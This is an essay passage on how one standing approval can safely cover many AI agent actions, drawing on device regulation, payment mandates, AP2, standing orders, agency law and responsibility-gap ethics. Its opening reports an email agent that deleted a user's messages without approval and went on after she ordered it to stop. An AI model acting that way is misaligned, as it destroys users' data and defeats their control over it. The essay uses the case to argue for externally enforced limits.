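These limits are useful only if they hold when the agent overlooks them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to SmarterArticles, the instruction to wait apparently dropped out when the system condensed her much larger real inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop. She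 couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Yue had approved no deletions, so even the broadest reading of her approval wouldn't have covered them. Her limit existed only as a sentence in the agent's memory. If the email system had refused every deletion without a valid approval, she would have kept all her mail even if the agent forgot that sentence. The bank should likewise keep its approvals in the payment and letter systems, where the head of lending can cancel one and stop every agent and sub-agent that relies on it.

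## How do regulated sectors let one approval cover many actions?

The fictional bank's head of lending wants the agent to make small loans that no officer will see. Device makers, payment companies, hospitals and ordinary employers face a similar problem, and each has rules for approving actions in advance.

### Changes to a medical device

Many medical devices need FDA authorisation before they can be sold. A company may want to retrain its AI software often, but it would normally need a separate authorisation for each significant change, as the law firm Foley explains in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. To avoid this, the company can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. National Law Review describes the result as advance authorisation for both the device and its later modifications.

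The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. In an invented example, a company sells software that marks possible tumours on adults' chest scans, and its plan contains:

1. A description of the planned changes. The company will retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner.
2. The method for developing, testing and introducing them. The retrained software must find at least 92% of the tumours in a set of 1,000 new scans, with no more false alarms than the old version.
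3. An assessment of their impact. Retraining could make the software worse on the original scanners, so half of the test scans will come from those.

If the retrained version finds 94% of the tumours and raises no extra false alarms, the company can release it without another submission. If it finds only 89%, the company can't release it under the plan, even though the plan lists this kind of change. The plan doesn't cover adapting the software for children's scans, so the company would have to go back to the FDA for that.

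The FDA approves the test but doesn't see each result before release. The company runs the test and has a commercial interest in passing, so it matters that the plan sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The company is responsible for the device whether or not it follows the plan. If it departs from the plan, it may also be selling a changed device without authorisation.

### One payment, a list of payments, or a mandate

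EU payment law starts from a narrow reading of approval, in which each approval covers one payment. When a customer pays online, her bank must normally check her identity by strong customer authentication, such as a password combined with her phone. The EU rules on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* require that she can see the amount and the payee, and that the resulting code is specific to both, which is called dynamic linking. The preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, gives the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as the reason. If she approves 50 euros for a bookshop and a fraudster substitutes his own account, the code becomes invalid. Each code also works only once, as the software company Twilio notes in *Understanding Dynamic Linking in PSD2*.

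A business can approve many payments with one authentication code. According to *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a question put to the European Banking Authority, the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. If a business pays 300 salaries totalling 750,000 euros, the approver can see all the payments beforehand, and adding a 301st payee would invalidate the code. Moving 1,000 euros from one employee's salary to another's would change neither the total nor the payees, so a code tied only to those two things would remain valid.

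A payment mandate covers future payments that can't be listed when the customer approves it. For example, a customer can authenticate once when she signs up with an electricity company, which then collects each month's bill until she cancels. The mandate covers a higher bill after a cold month, but not a charge for a boiler she never ordered. If she didn't authorise a payment, EU law generally requires her bank to refund her.

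Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would not let an AI agent's purchases skip authentication as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as an electricity company's monthly collection. The customer is absent in both cases, but an agent buys because the customer asked it to, so the merchant hasn't initiated the purchase. A standing mandate given to the merchant itself would still work.

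The regulation isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to none on 29 October, but Parliament still has to vote, as Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026).

### How a protocol for AI shoppers encodes the choice

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced it would develop payment standards for agents, starting from AP2 and a proposal by Mastercard.

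AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* offers two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the finished order and signs a "closed" mandate for those goods at that price. In the autonomous mode, the user signs an "open" mandate that contains only limits, and the agent later finds goods within those limits and signs the closed mandate itself. The merchant and the companies handling the payment receive both mandates and check one against the other.

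AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including the permitted merchants, a price range, a total budget, a range of dates, and how often the agent may pay. In the running example in the protocol's documentation, the user lets the agent buy a particular pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to 200 dollars, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent finds them for 199 dollars, but a price of 205 dollars would fail the check because it exceeds the limit.

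These limits resemble the fields for tools, time and cost in OpenAI's scope of autonomy, but here the other parties to the purchase enforce them. Ordinary program code, not a language model, must check the limits, and no language model may run the screen on which the user signs. If 205 dollars is over the limit, the agent can't pay it, even if it infers that the user would agree.

The protocol also guards against reuse of an approval. An agent with permission to buy one pair of shoes could otherwise order a pair from each of three shops, so it must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. If the approval sets a total budget, somebody must also keep a running total of earlier payments.

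If a merchant isn't sure that an item meets the user's request, it can ask the user to approve the actual order, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. This replaces the standing approval with a one-off approval. In the EU, customers may have to approve each order anyway, because the dynamic linking rule ties a payment's authentication to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate for "up to 200 dollars" sets only a maximum, so it doesn't seem to satisfy that rule unless an exemption applies.

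The Banking Industry Architecture Network (BIAN), which has a rival design, criticises AP2 in its *Agent Governance Protocol* for having no quick way to shut out a compromised agent and for not recording who approved the user's limits or under what policy. The criticism uses the terms of an older version of AP2. Signed open mandates now address part of it, and a one-hour expiry limits the damage a compromised agent can do. But a mandate for 12 monthly payments can't expire after an hour, so the bank would still want a way to cancel it.

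AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the user and the merchant agreed to, but the protocol doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong and leaves others to resolve disputes. The defence and security institute RUSI asks in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* who should bear the loss if a fraudster tricks an agent into paying him. Such a payment could meet every limit the user set.

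Banks often lack the evidence to judge these cases. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way to share what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is also planning a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

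Practical experience is limited so far. In July 2026, Lumar, which tracks the adoption of such protocols, listed AP2 as in early pilots and had found no verified production use by an outside company.

### Standing orders in hospitals

A standing order lets a nurse begin a treatment when a patient meets listed conditions, without first asking a doctor. American hospitals were briefly unable to use such orders this way in 2008, after the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, issued new guidance in February. According to *CMS memo OKs use of standing orders*, starting a protocol now required "an order from a practitioner responsible for the patient's care", even if the hospital's medical staff had already approved the protocol. A nurse could no longer give aspirin to a patient who arrived with chest pain, or acetaminophen to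 a feverish child, until a doctor had approved it for that patient.

Emergency nurses objected, and one warns in Relias Media's *CMS says yes, ED nurses can use standing orders* that patients would wait longer for treatment without standing orders. In October 2008, CMS issued a clarifying memo that lets the nurse act first. Staff must then enter the order in the patient's record as soon as possible, and the patient's physician must authenticate it.

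The 2012 rule *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions*, published in the Federal Register, says that a hospital's medical staff, nursing and pharmacy must all approve a standing order, and that the order must follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* adds that the leaders of those groups must review the orders regularly and that each order needs clear criteria for when to start it.

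A standing order therefore involves two approvals. The hospital's leaders approve the class of treatments in advance, and a physician signs for the individual patient afterwards. The patient has already had the aspirin by the time she signs, but her signature records a doctor's name for each use and gives her a chance to notice if nurses are misapplying the order.

Suppose a standing order lets nurses give aspirin to adults with chest pain who have no aspirin allergy. The leaders who approved it answer for whether it is sound medicine, and the nurse answers for checking the allergy. If the patient is allergic, the order doesn't apply and the nurse needs to call a doctor. She can also call one when a patient meets every condition but something seems wrong. This makes standing orders a weaker precedent for AI agents, because the hospital relies on a trained person to recognise unforeseen cases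 as well as on the written conditions.

### When a company must honour what its representative did

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as an employee who signs contracts for her company, which is called the principal. The rules vary between countries, but English and American law distinguish several ways an employee's act can bind the company.

The employee has actual authority if the company has given it to her. It can be express, as when her contract lets her buy office supplies. It can also be implied, covering the ordinary steps her job requires, such as arranging delivery. A company can also create implied authority by its conduct. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead*, an English case from the 1960s, a company's chairman repeatedly made large commitments by himself and told the board afterwards. The board accepted this practice, and the Court of Appeal held that he had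 implied actual authority.

Apparent authority is the authority a person appears to outsiders to have. Lord Denning, one of the judges in that case, gave the example of a managing director whose board forbids him to order goods worth more than £500. If he orders £1,000 worth from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the company still has to pay, and the director has to answer to the company for exceeding the limit.

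If the employee had neither kind of authority, the company can ratify the act afterwards, which makes it binding as if she had been authorised from the start. The company generally has to know the important facts when it ratifies, and it must accept the whole transaction. If it refuses to ratify, the outsider may have a claim against the employee for wrongly presenting herself as authorised.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law from 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On this view, a letter from the bank's AI agent counts as the bank's own letter. Other lawyers would apply agency rules by analogy, because an AI agent, like an employee, chooses steps that nobody spelled out.

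The two views often lead to the same result. If the AI agent offers a customer 2,400 euros despite the 2,000-euro limit, the bank would probably have to honour the offer on either view, since the customer could not have known about the limit. If it offers 200,000 euros at zero interest to someone who asked for 2,000, the bank could probably refuse to honour the offer on either view. If agency law applies by analogy, the reason is that no reasonable customer would believe the bank had authorised the offer. If the AI agent is a tool, the bank would have to argue that the customer knew the offer was a mistake.

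Implied authority is harder to transfer. Under American law, it depends on what the representative reasonably believed the principal wanted, and it's unclear what that means for software. A court could ask what a sensible employee would have understood from the same instructions, or it could look only at the limits the bank wrote down. An instruction to "confirm the applicant's income" might cover a call to her employer under the first approach but not the second, and neither would cover using the fraud team's login.

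None of the employee's personal liability carries over to an AI agent. An agent that exceeds its limits has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, so the loss falls on the bank, its supplier or the customer.

Ratification applies easily to AI-assisted decisions, because a person makes the later decision. The head of lending could ratify the four loans to self-employed applicants that looked sound, once she had read the files. If she clicked "confirm all" on a list of 30 without opening any, she might not know enough for the ratification to be valid.

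### The four precedents compared

| | Device change plan | Payment mandate | Standing order | Authority in agency law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver accepts in advance | Listed kinds of change to a device | Later payments to one merchant | A treatment for patients who meet set criteria | Acts within a role or instruction |
| Limits | The listed changes and the tests they must pass | The agreement between customer and merchant | The criteria for starting treatment | What the principal said, did or allowed |
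| Monitoring | The maker tests each change before release | The customer checks her statements | A physician signs each use, and leaders review the order | Left to the principal |
| What ends it | A change outside the plan needs a new submission | The customer cancels, or the agreement ends | Leaders withdraw or change the order | The principal withdraws it, or the task is done |
| Who answers inside the limits | The maker | The customer, who owes the money | The leaders for the order, the nurse for applying it, the physician for the patient's care | The principal |
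| Who answers outside them | The maker, which needs a new authorisation for a significant change | Generally the customer's bank first, by refunding her | The nurse, who had no order to rely on | The principal if authority was apparent or it ratifies, otherwise often the representative |

All four approvals cover a defined class of actions, have limits, and make some person or organisation responsible for it. They differ most in monitoring. The device maker has to test each change, and the physician has to sign each use of a standing order. Agency law lets the company decide how closely to monitor its employees, which is one reason a board can discover that it has allowed a practice it never discussed.

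Approvals also differ in when they end. A payment mandate, such as one for a gym membership, can continue for years because the customer forgets about it. An AI agent could use a forgotten approval far more often than a gym would, so the bank has a stronger reason to set an expiry date.

### A standing approval for loans below 2,000 euros

The head of lending could combine the useful parts of these precedents in a written approval:

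| Part | What the approval says |
|---|---|
| Class | New loans below 2,000 euros to existing customers with three payslips from the same employer. Refusals go to an officer. |
| Limits | The bank pays only into an account in the borrower's own name. The payment system enforces a daily total of 100,000 euros and a cap of 2,000 euros on each customer's small loans. |
| Monitoring | An officer re-decides 50 loans a month without seeing the agent's decision. |
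| New versions of the agent | A new version may use the approval only after passing a fixed test. |
| End | 31 December 2027, or earlier if six of the 50 monthly loans are wrong or the head of lending cancels it. |
| Who answers | The head of lending, by name, and her successor once he has signed for it. |

Because refusals go to an officer, the agent cannot turn an applicant away without a human decision. The restriction to accounts in the customer's name comes from the payment rules. A fraudster who fooled the agent would also need control of such an account.

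The test for new versions comes from the FDA's model. Without a test, the approval would have to end every time the bank updated its agent. To create the test, the bank could collect 500 old applications, have several experienced officers agree on the right answer to each, and keep the files away from the agent's developers. A new version would pass if it made at most 32 errors. A version that was wrong 5% of the time, like the current agent, would fail by chance about once in 15 tests. A version that was wrong 10% of the time would pass in fewer than one test in 100.

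The test covers only the kind of change the head of lending approved. If the new version also accepted bank statements as proof of income, it would need a new decision from her even if it scored perfectly on the test.

If the bank copied the hospital's rule in full, an officer would have to review each of the 60 small loans made in a day. At 12 minutes per loan, this would take 12 hours a day, while the monthly sample takes ten hours a month. The bank could save time by copying only the requirement to record the order each time, naming the standing approval and its version in each loan file.

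Another option comes from batch payments. The bank could hold the day's small loans until five o'clock and have an officer release them with one signature, after seeing the total and the list of borrowers. She might notice that there were 140 loans instead of the usual 60, or that ten borrowers had opened their accounts on the same day. She could not spot a misread payslip, so the record should show that she approved the release of the batch, not each application.

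Some loans will still get past the limits. Suppose a software fault lets the agent lend 2,300 euros on 3 June, and the head of lending finds out on 9 June. The borrower can probably hold the bank to the loan whether or not the head of lending ratifies it. If the head of lending reads the file and accepts the loan, the log should read "paid outside the standing approval on 3 June, ratified on 9 June". An entry that showed only the ratification would hide the fault from whoever decides whether to continue the standing approval.

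## Does a human approver close the responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, and adding a human approver is a common proposal for avoiding one. The bank's standing approval names the head of lending as the person who answers for small loans. A complainant therefore knows whom to ask, but that doesn't make it fair to blame her for everything the agent does.

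### Matthias's argument

The idea comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold somebody responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for how she uses it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
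3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. When such a machine does harm, it may therefore be unfair to blame either of them.
5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work. It has to find some way of dealing with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns by trial and error where to wait for passengers. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias argues that mistakes are part of how such a system learns, so a better programmer could not have removed them.

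This argument applies only partly to the bank's agent. A language model that stays the same between releases is easier to predict than the lift, because the bank can test it on 500 old files before using it. But the head of lending learns from the test only that the agent gets about 5% of cases wrong, not which ones. Matthias doesn't think such statistics settle who is responsible for a particular error. The agent's behaviour can also change between releases, as it did when the agent wrote in its notes that the bank accepts account statements.

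### Four gaps at the bank

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the gap in culpability. They also point out that a gap can appear without machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced gaps long before AI, through the problem of many hands.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
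| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for a wrong | A payroll company changes its payslips overnight, the agent misreads them, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her reasons to others | A refused applicant asks the officer why, and she knows only that the agent recommended it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their conduct to a body entitled to question and judge them | The bank runs a state loan scheme. Parliament asks the ministry why so few farmers got loans, but only the software supplier knows how the agent ranks them |
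| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and who are able and willing to fulfil it | The agent's product manager tracks only its speed and thinks wrong refusals are somebody else's concern |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the supplier added a full explanation to every refusal, the officer could answer the applicant's question. But an explanation that arrived after the letter had gone out wouldn't have helped anyone prevent the mistake. A compensation fund would pay the applicant, but it wouldn't give the product manager a reason to look at wrong refusals.

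### Why sceptics doubt that there is a gap

Sceptics reply that people make many choices before a machine acts. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict. She sends it out without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high.

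A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everyone took reasonable care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe such a case, in which someone's conduct would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had done the damage, but deserves none because the machine was autonomous. He accepts that such cases may exist but thinks nobody has specified one.

At the bank, developers chose how to test the agent, the head of lending chose to use it despite a 5% error rate, and a manager decided how many officers to employ. Each can owe the applicant a justification. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsible people and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

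Another sceptical argument is that responsibility gaps exist but can be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute it to Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Society accepts such collapses, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept similar failures from AI if the risk is as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it.

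Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable. But they reply that the comparison with bridges assumes people can settle what reasonable care means for AI in the same way, which is what the sceptics need to show. If the standard is "as low as technology allows", engineers will in effect decide when they have done enough. They may honestly believe they have, even when the people they harmed have good reason to disagree.

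In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt describes a case that comes close to meeting Königs's challenge. It resembles the story of Herbert, the manager whose accredited hiring software was biased against Black women, except that this software rejects applicants by itself. Everyone seems to have been careful. The developers tested the software for bias but found none, because the bias appears only for certain combinations of race and gender.

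Even so, such a gap may not last. Once somebody discovers the bias, anyone who keeps using the software unchanged is negligent. Similarly, the bank may have an excuse for the first payslip its agent misreads after a layout change, but it has little excuse for the hundredth.

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would not matter much even if they existed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can reliably escape blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. That objection is mostly about words. Königs's distinction between blame and the moral duty to pay for damage matters more to the applicant. If that duty can exist without blame, the bank might owe her money even when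 nobody there deserves blame.

### What an approver can and cannot add

Matthias dismissed human approval in a footnote. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He wrote that the "trivial solution" would be to have an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but that nobody would need the machines if each one could have an expert in control of it.

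This goes too far, since checking a decision can take much less time than preparing it. Matthias argues more convincingly that a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does or acts too fast for her. For example, nobody could direct 16 lifts in a 90-floor building in real time.

The agent's developers could not have foreseen that it would misread a particular payslip, but the loan officer can check the payslip herself. Whether it is fair to blame her for an error depends on how she came to approve the agent's recommendation. In each version below, the agent recommends refusal because it reads an income of 2,400 euros as 1,400, and the officer signs.

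| How the officer came to sign | Whom it is fair to blame |
|---|---|
| She had 12 minutes and access to the payslip, but never opened it | The officer |
| The head of lending had given her 20 seconds per file and no access to the payslip | The head of lending |
| A manager at the supplier knew that the agent misread this kind of payslip and told nobody | The supplier's manager |
| Everyone had been careful, but the payslip's new layout was confusing and she misread it too | Possibly nobody |

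If the head of lending or the supplier's manager is at fault, there is no responsibility gap, and the officer's signature only directs blame to the wrong person. If everyone was careful, there may be a gap, but her signature does not fill it. It is fair to blame her only if she could reasonably have caught the error. So the changes that make a review useful, such as more time and access to documents, also make it fairer to hold the reviewer responsible.

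The experiments on review complicate even the clearest case. In Anthropic's test, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. When nearly everyone in a role fails in the same way, it seems unfair to put all the blame on one of them, even though carelessness isn't acceptable just because it is common. An organisation that knows these results and still relies on human approval deserves some of the blame.

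### Can a signature create responsibility?

Perhaps the officer could become responsible simply by declaring that she takes responsibility. People can change what they owe each other just by speaking, as they do when they give consent. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) asks whether taking responsibility for AI works the same way.

He rejects Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander can and must agree in advance to be liable to blame and punishment for whatever her autonomous weapons do. He defends a weaker power, which lets people make themselves morally answerable, before or after the fact, for harm that an AI system causes.

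Kiener's distinction suggests that a head of lending who signs the bank's standing approval can commit to answering for its results without becoming culpable for a mistake she had no means of preventing. Applicants can then expect her to explain what went wrong, which helps with the gaps in accountability.

An officer whose job depends on signing is also in a poor position to volunteer for responsibility. If the bank printed "I take full responsibility" above the signature line, she would be accepting a burden on terms the bank had set, and the bank would have a strong motive to favour itself.

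### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is the version of meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018. It has two conditions, tracking and tracing, and an approver's signature does not guarantee either.

Tracking requires the whole system of people, software and procedures to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant people's reasons. Suppose the bank wants to refuse only applicants who can't repay, but the agent refuses everyone from certain postcodes. If officers approve these refusals without checking them, the system fails to track the bank's reason, even though a person has approved every letter. If officers reliably catch them, the system meets the condition, because tracking applies to the people and software together.

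Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, running or using the system understands what it can and can't do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her to account for what it does, and be capable of living up to that role. At the bank, an engineer may know that the agent misreads some payslips but feel no duty towards applicants, while the officer feels that duty but doesn't know about the flaw. Tracing then fails because neither of them has both the knowledge and the sense of duty.

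On this theory, a human approver isn't strictly necessary either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that a self-driving car in its own lane, with signs it can read, might be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it. The bank's small loans could qualify too if the agent responds to the right facts and the head of lending understands its limits.

The theory is less helpful when people's reasons conflict, as when shareholders want few defaults and applicants want the benefit of the doubt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would have the bank identify everyone involved and where their reasons conflict, but their two conditions don't determine whose reasons should take priority.

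### The moral crumple zone

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, ready to intervene. Chiodo and colleagues draw on the official investigation to describe the final seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian, but its software had no category for somebody crossing outside a crossing. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other" |
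| 1.5 | The car predicted a collision |
| 0.2 | The car warned the operator |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

Prosecutors charged the operator. Chiodo and colleagues complain that the law did not hold Uber accountable at all.

Madeleine Elish calls somebody in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the machine and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may then stay in use. If the bank dismissed an officer over a wrong refusal but didn't fix the agent, the agent would go on misreading the same payslips.

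The operator in the crash seems to deserve some blame, because she might have braked in time if she had been watching the road. But the warning came too late for her to act on it. Uber had expected her to hold her hands and foot just off the controls, and she had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also blame Uber, which chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies.

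### A formal analysis of the person's role

Chiodo and colleagues also use the theory of computation to define how much a person contributes to a decision. They treat the AI system as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. In this case the source is a person. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The power to stop the program doesn't count. The number of real queries gives three kinds of set-up:

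| Set-up | Real queries | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The officer can stop the refusal but can't change it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer becomes the result | The officer reads the finished file and chooses a refusal, the full loan or a smaller one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | The agent asks whether a bonus is regular pay, recalculates, and then asks about the next doubtful item |

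Several small questions can be much easier to answer than one large one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,048,576 outcomes, too many for anyone to choose sensibly from a list. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because the person learns something about what the program is doing from each question.

They sort failures into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only the fourth concerns the approver. They find all five in the Uber crash. The software could not classify the pedestrian, the operator had no time to react to the warning, the set-up allowed her to watch a video, she wasn't paying attention, and the law did not hold the company to account. The categories grew out of ethics consultations for start-ups between 2020 and 2022, so they work better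 as a checklist than as evidence of how often each failure occurs.

Each set-up also has its own typical weaknesses. Somebody who only monitors is prone to boredom and excessive trust. Endpoint action depends entirely on one judgment and one screen. In an involved interaction, people may tire or lose track of who should do what, and many exchanges can hide how little the person's answers change.

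The paper's boldest claim is that explaining a decision and assigning legal responsibility for it involve an "unavoidable" trade-off. Suppose a loan officer answers ten questions while an AI agent prepares a loan that later fails. The log shows much of how the decision was made, but each answer influenced what the agent did next, so it is hard to tell which answer, if any, led to the failure. If the officer had only clicked "approve" at the end, it would be easy to identify her part in the decision but hard to follow the agent's reasoning.

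The tension is real, but "unavoidable" seems too strong. The definitions of the three set-ups don't mention responsibility, so the trade-off isn't a mathematical result. If the bank has saved that version of the agent and all its data, it can rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the loan would still have been made. Testing ten yes-or-no answers this way takes ten reruns, but answers can also matter in combination, and there are 1,024 combinations. A changed answer may also lead the agent to ask a new question.

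The simpler set-ups also leave responsibility less clear than the trade-off suggests. A single click identifies who approved a loan, but it doesn't show that the approver could have known the decision was wrong. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making the approver a scapegoat.

### Whom people actually blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with 780 people in total. Participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and he dies. Participants then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

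In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the system's decision ("in the loop"), could intervene when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Participants rated the nurse almost the same in the first two versions. Taking her out of the loop changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. It also changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board, but not those of the AI system.

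When assigning blame, participants barely distinguished between a person who approves decisions and one who monitors them. An officer who watches letters go out and can stop them could therefore expect about as much blame as one who approves each letter.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. These effects were modest, explaining roughly 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. The nurse's rating didn't change detectably, even though the nurse had to work with a system that those higher up had designed badly.

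This is the pattern we would expect from Elish's term. But both experiments used stories about fatal hospital mistakes, and people may judge a refused loan differently.

### Mock jurors and the penalty for disagreeing with AI

In other experiments, participants acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which a radiologist misses a patient's brain bleed. When the AI system had missed it too, half of the participants sided with the patient. This fell to a third when the researchers told them how often the system's all-clear results were wrong. The study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, warns of an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss something the AI found.

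A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested a way to reduce this penalty. All 282 participants read about a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it.

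Participants sided with the patient in 75% of cases (106 of 142) when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in 53% (74 of 140) when he had read it twice. The mistake and the injury were the same. Participants may have thought that the radiologist took more care when he read the scan twice, or that his disagreement with the AI was more considered, but the experiment doesn't show which.

A study of cancer treatment separates the effect of following the AI from the effect of following normal practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The participants read about a patient who came to harm after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, with or against the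 AI's advice. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The Americans' average ratings were:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, slightly more than the 0.29 points gained by giving the standard dose. The German results were less regular, but when the AI recommended standard care, participants in all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it.

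These participants read short texts and answered individually, without hearing lawyers argue or deliberating with other jurors. But if real juries and employers react similarly, an approver has a selfish reason to agree with the machine. An officer who approves a wrong recommendation can point out that the agent made the same mistake, but she has no such defense if she overrules a correct one. This could weaken the independent check the bank is paying for.

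### When blame is fair

These experiments measure what people think after reading that something went badly wrong, so they can't show who deserves blame. The mock jurors in the follow-up knew that the AI had been right about the brain scan, which the radiologist didn't know at the time. To judge him fairly, they would need to know how often the system's warnings were false. Overruling a warning could be quite reasonable if nine in ten were false, but if only one in a hundred were, he would have needed a very good reason.

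*In the loop, out of sync* argues that popular judgments still matter for regulation, because people may see rules that clash with their intuitions as arbitrary and be less willing to comply. That is a good reason to explain a rule, but a weaker reason to base it on those intuitions. If the public blames a nurse about equally whether her hospital set up the system well or badly, a law that followed public opinion would be unfair to nurses and do little to make hospitals improve their systems.

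The bank can make fair judgments easier by recording the conditions of each review. The record of the refused mortgage contained the officer's name, her role and the documents she opened. It should also state how many files she had to review that day, whether she had the power to grant the loan, what the bank had told her about the agent's errors, and who set those conditions. If she had 100 files and had never been told that the agent misreads payslips, an investigator would know from the record to question the person who set up her job.

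## Who answers under the rules of each sector?

An investigator may find that a bank officer approved a wrong refusal because her manager gave her too many files. The sector's rules determine whether the officer, the manager, the bank or its software supplier has to answer for the mistake. Those rules also influence how each behaves before anything goes wrong.

| Who answers | What this gives them reason to do | How it can go wrong |
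|---|---|---|
| The signer | Check carefully, or refuse to sign | Her employer can keep overloading her, because she takes the blame |
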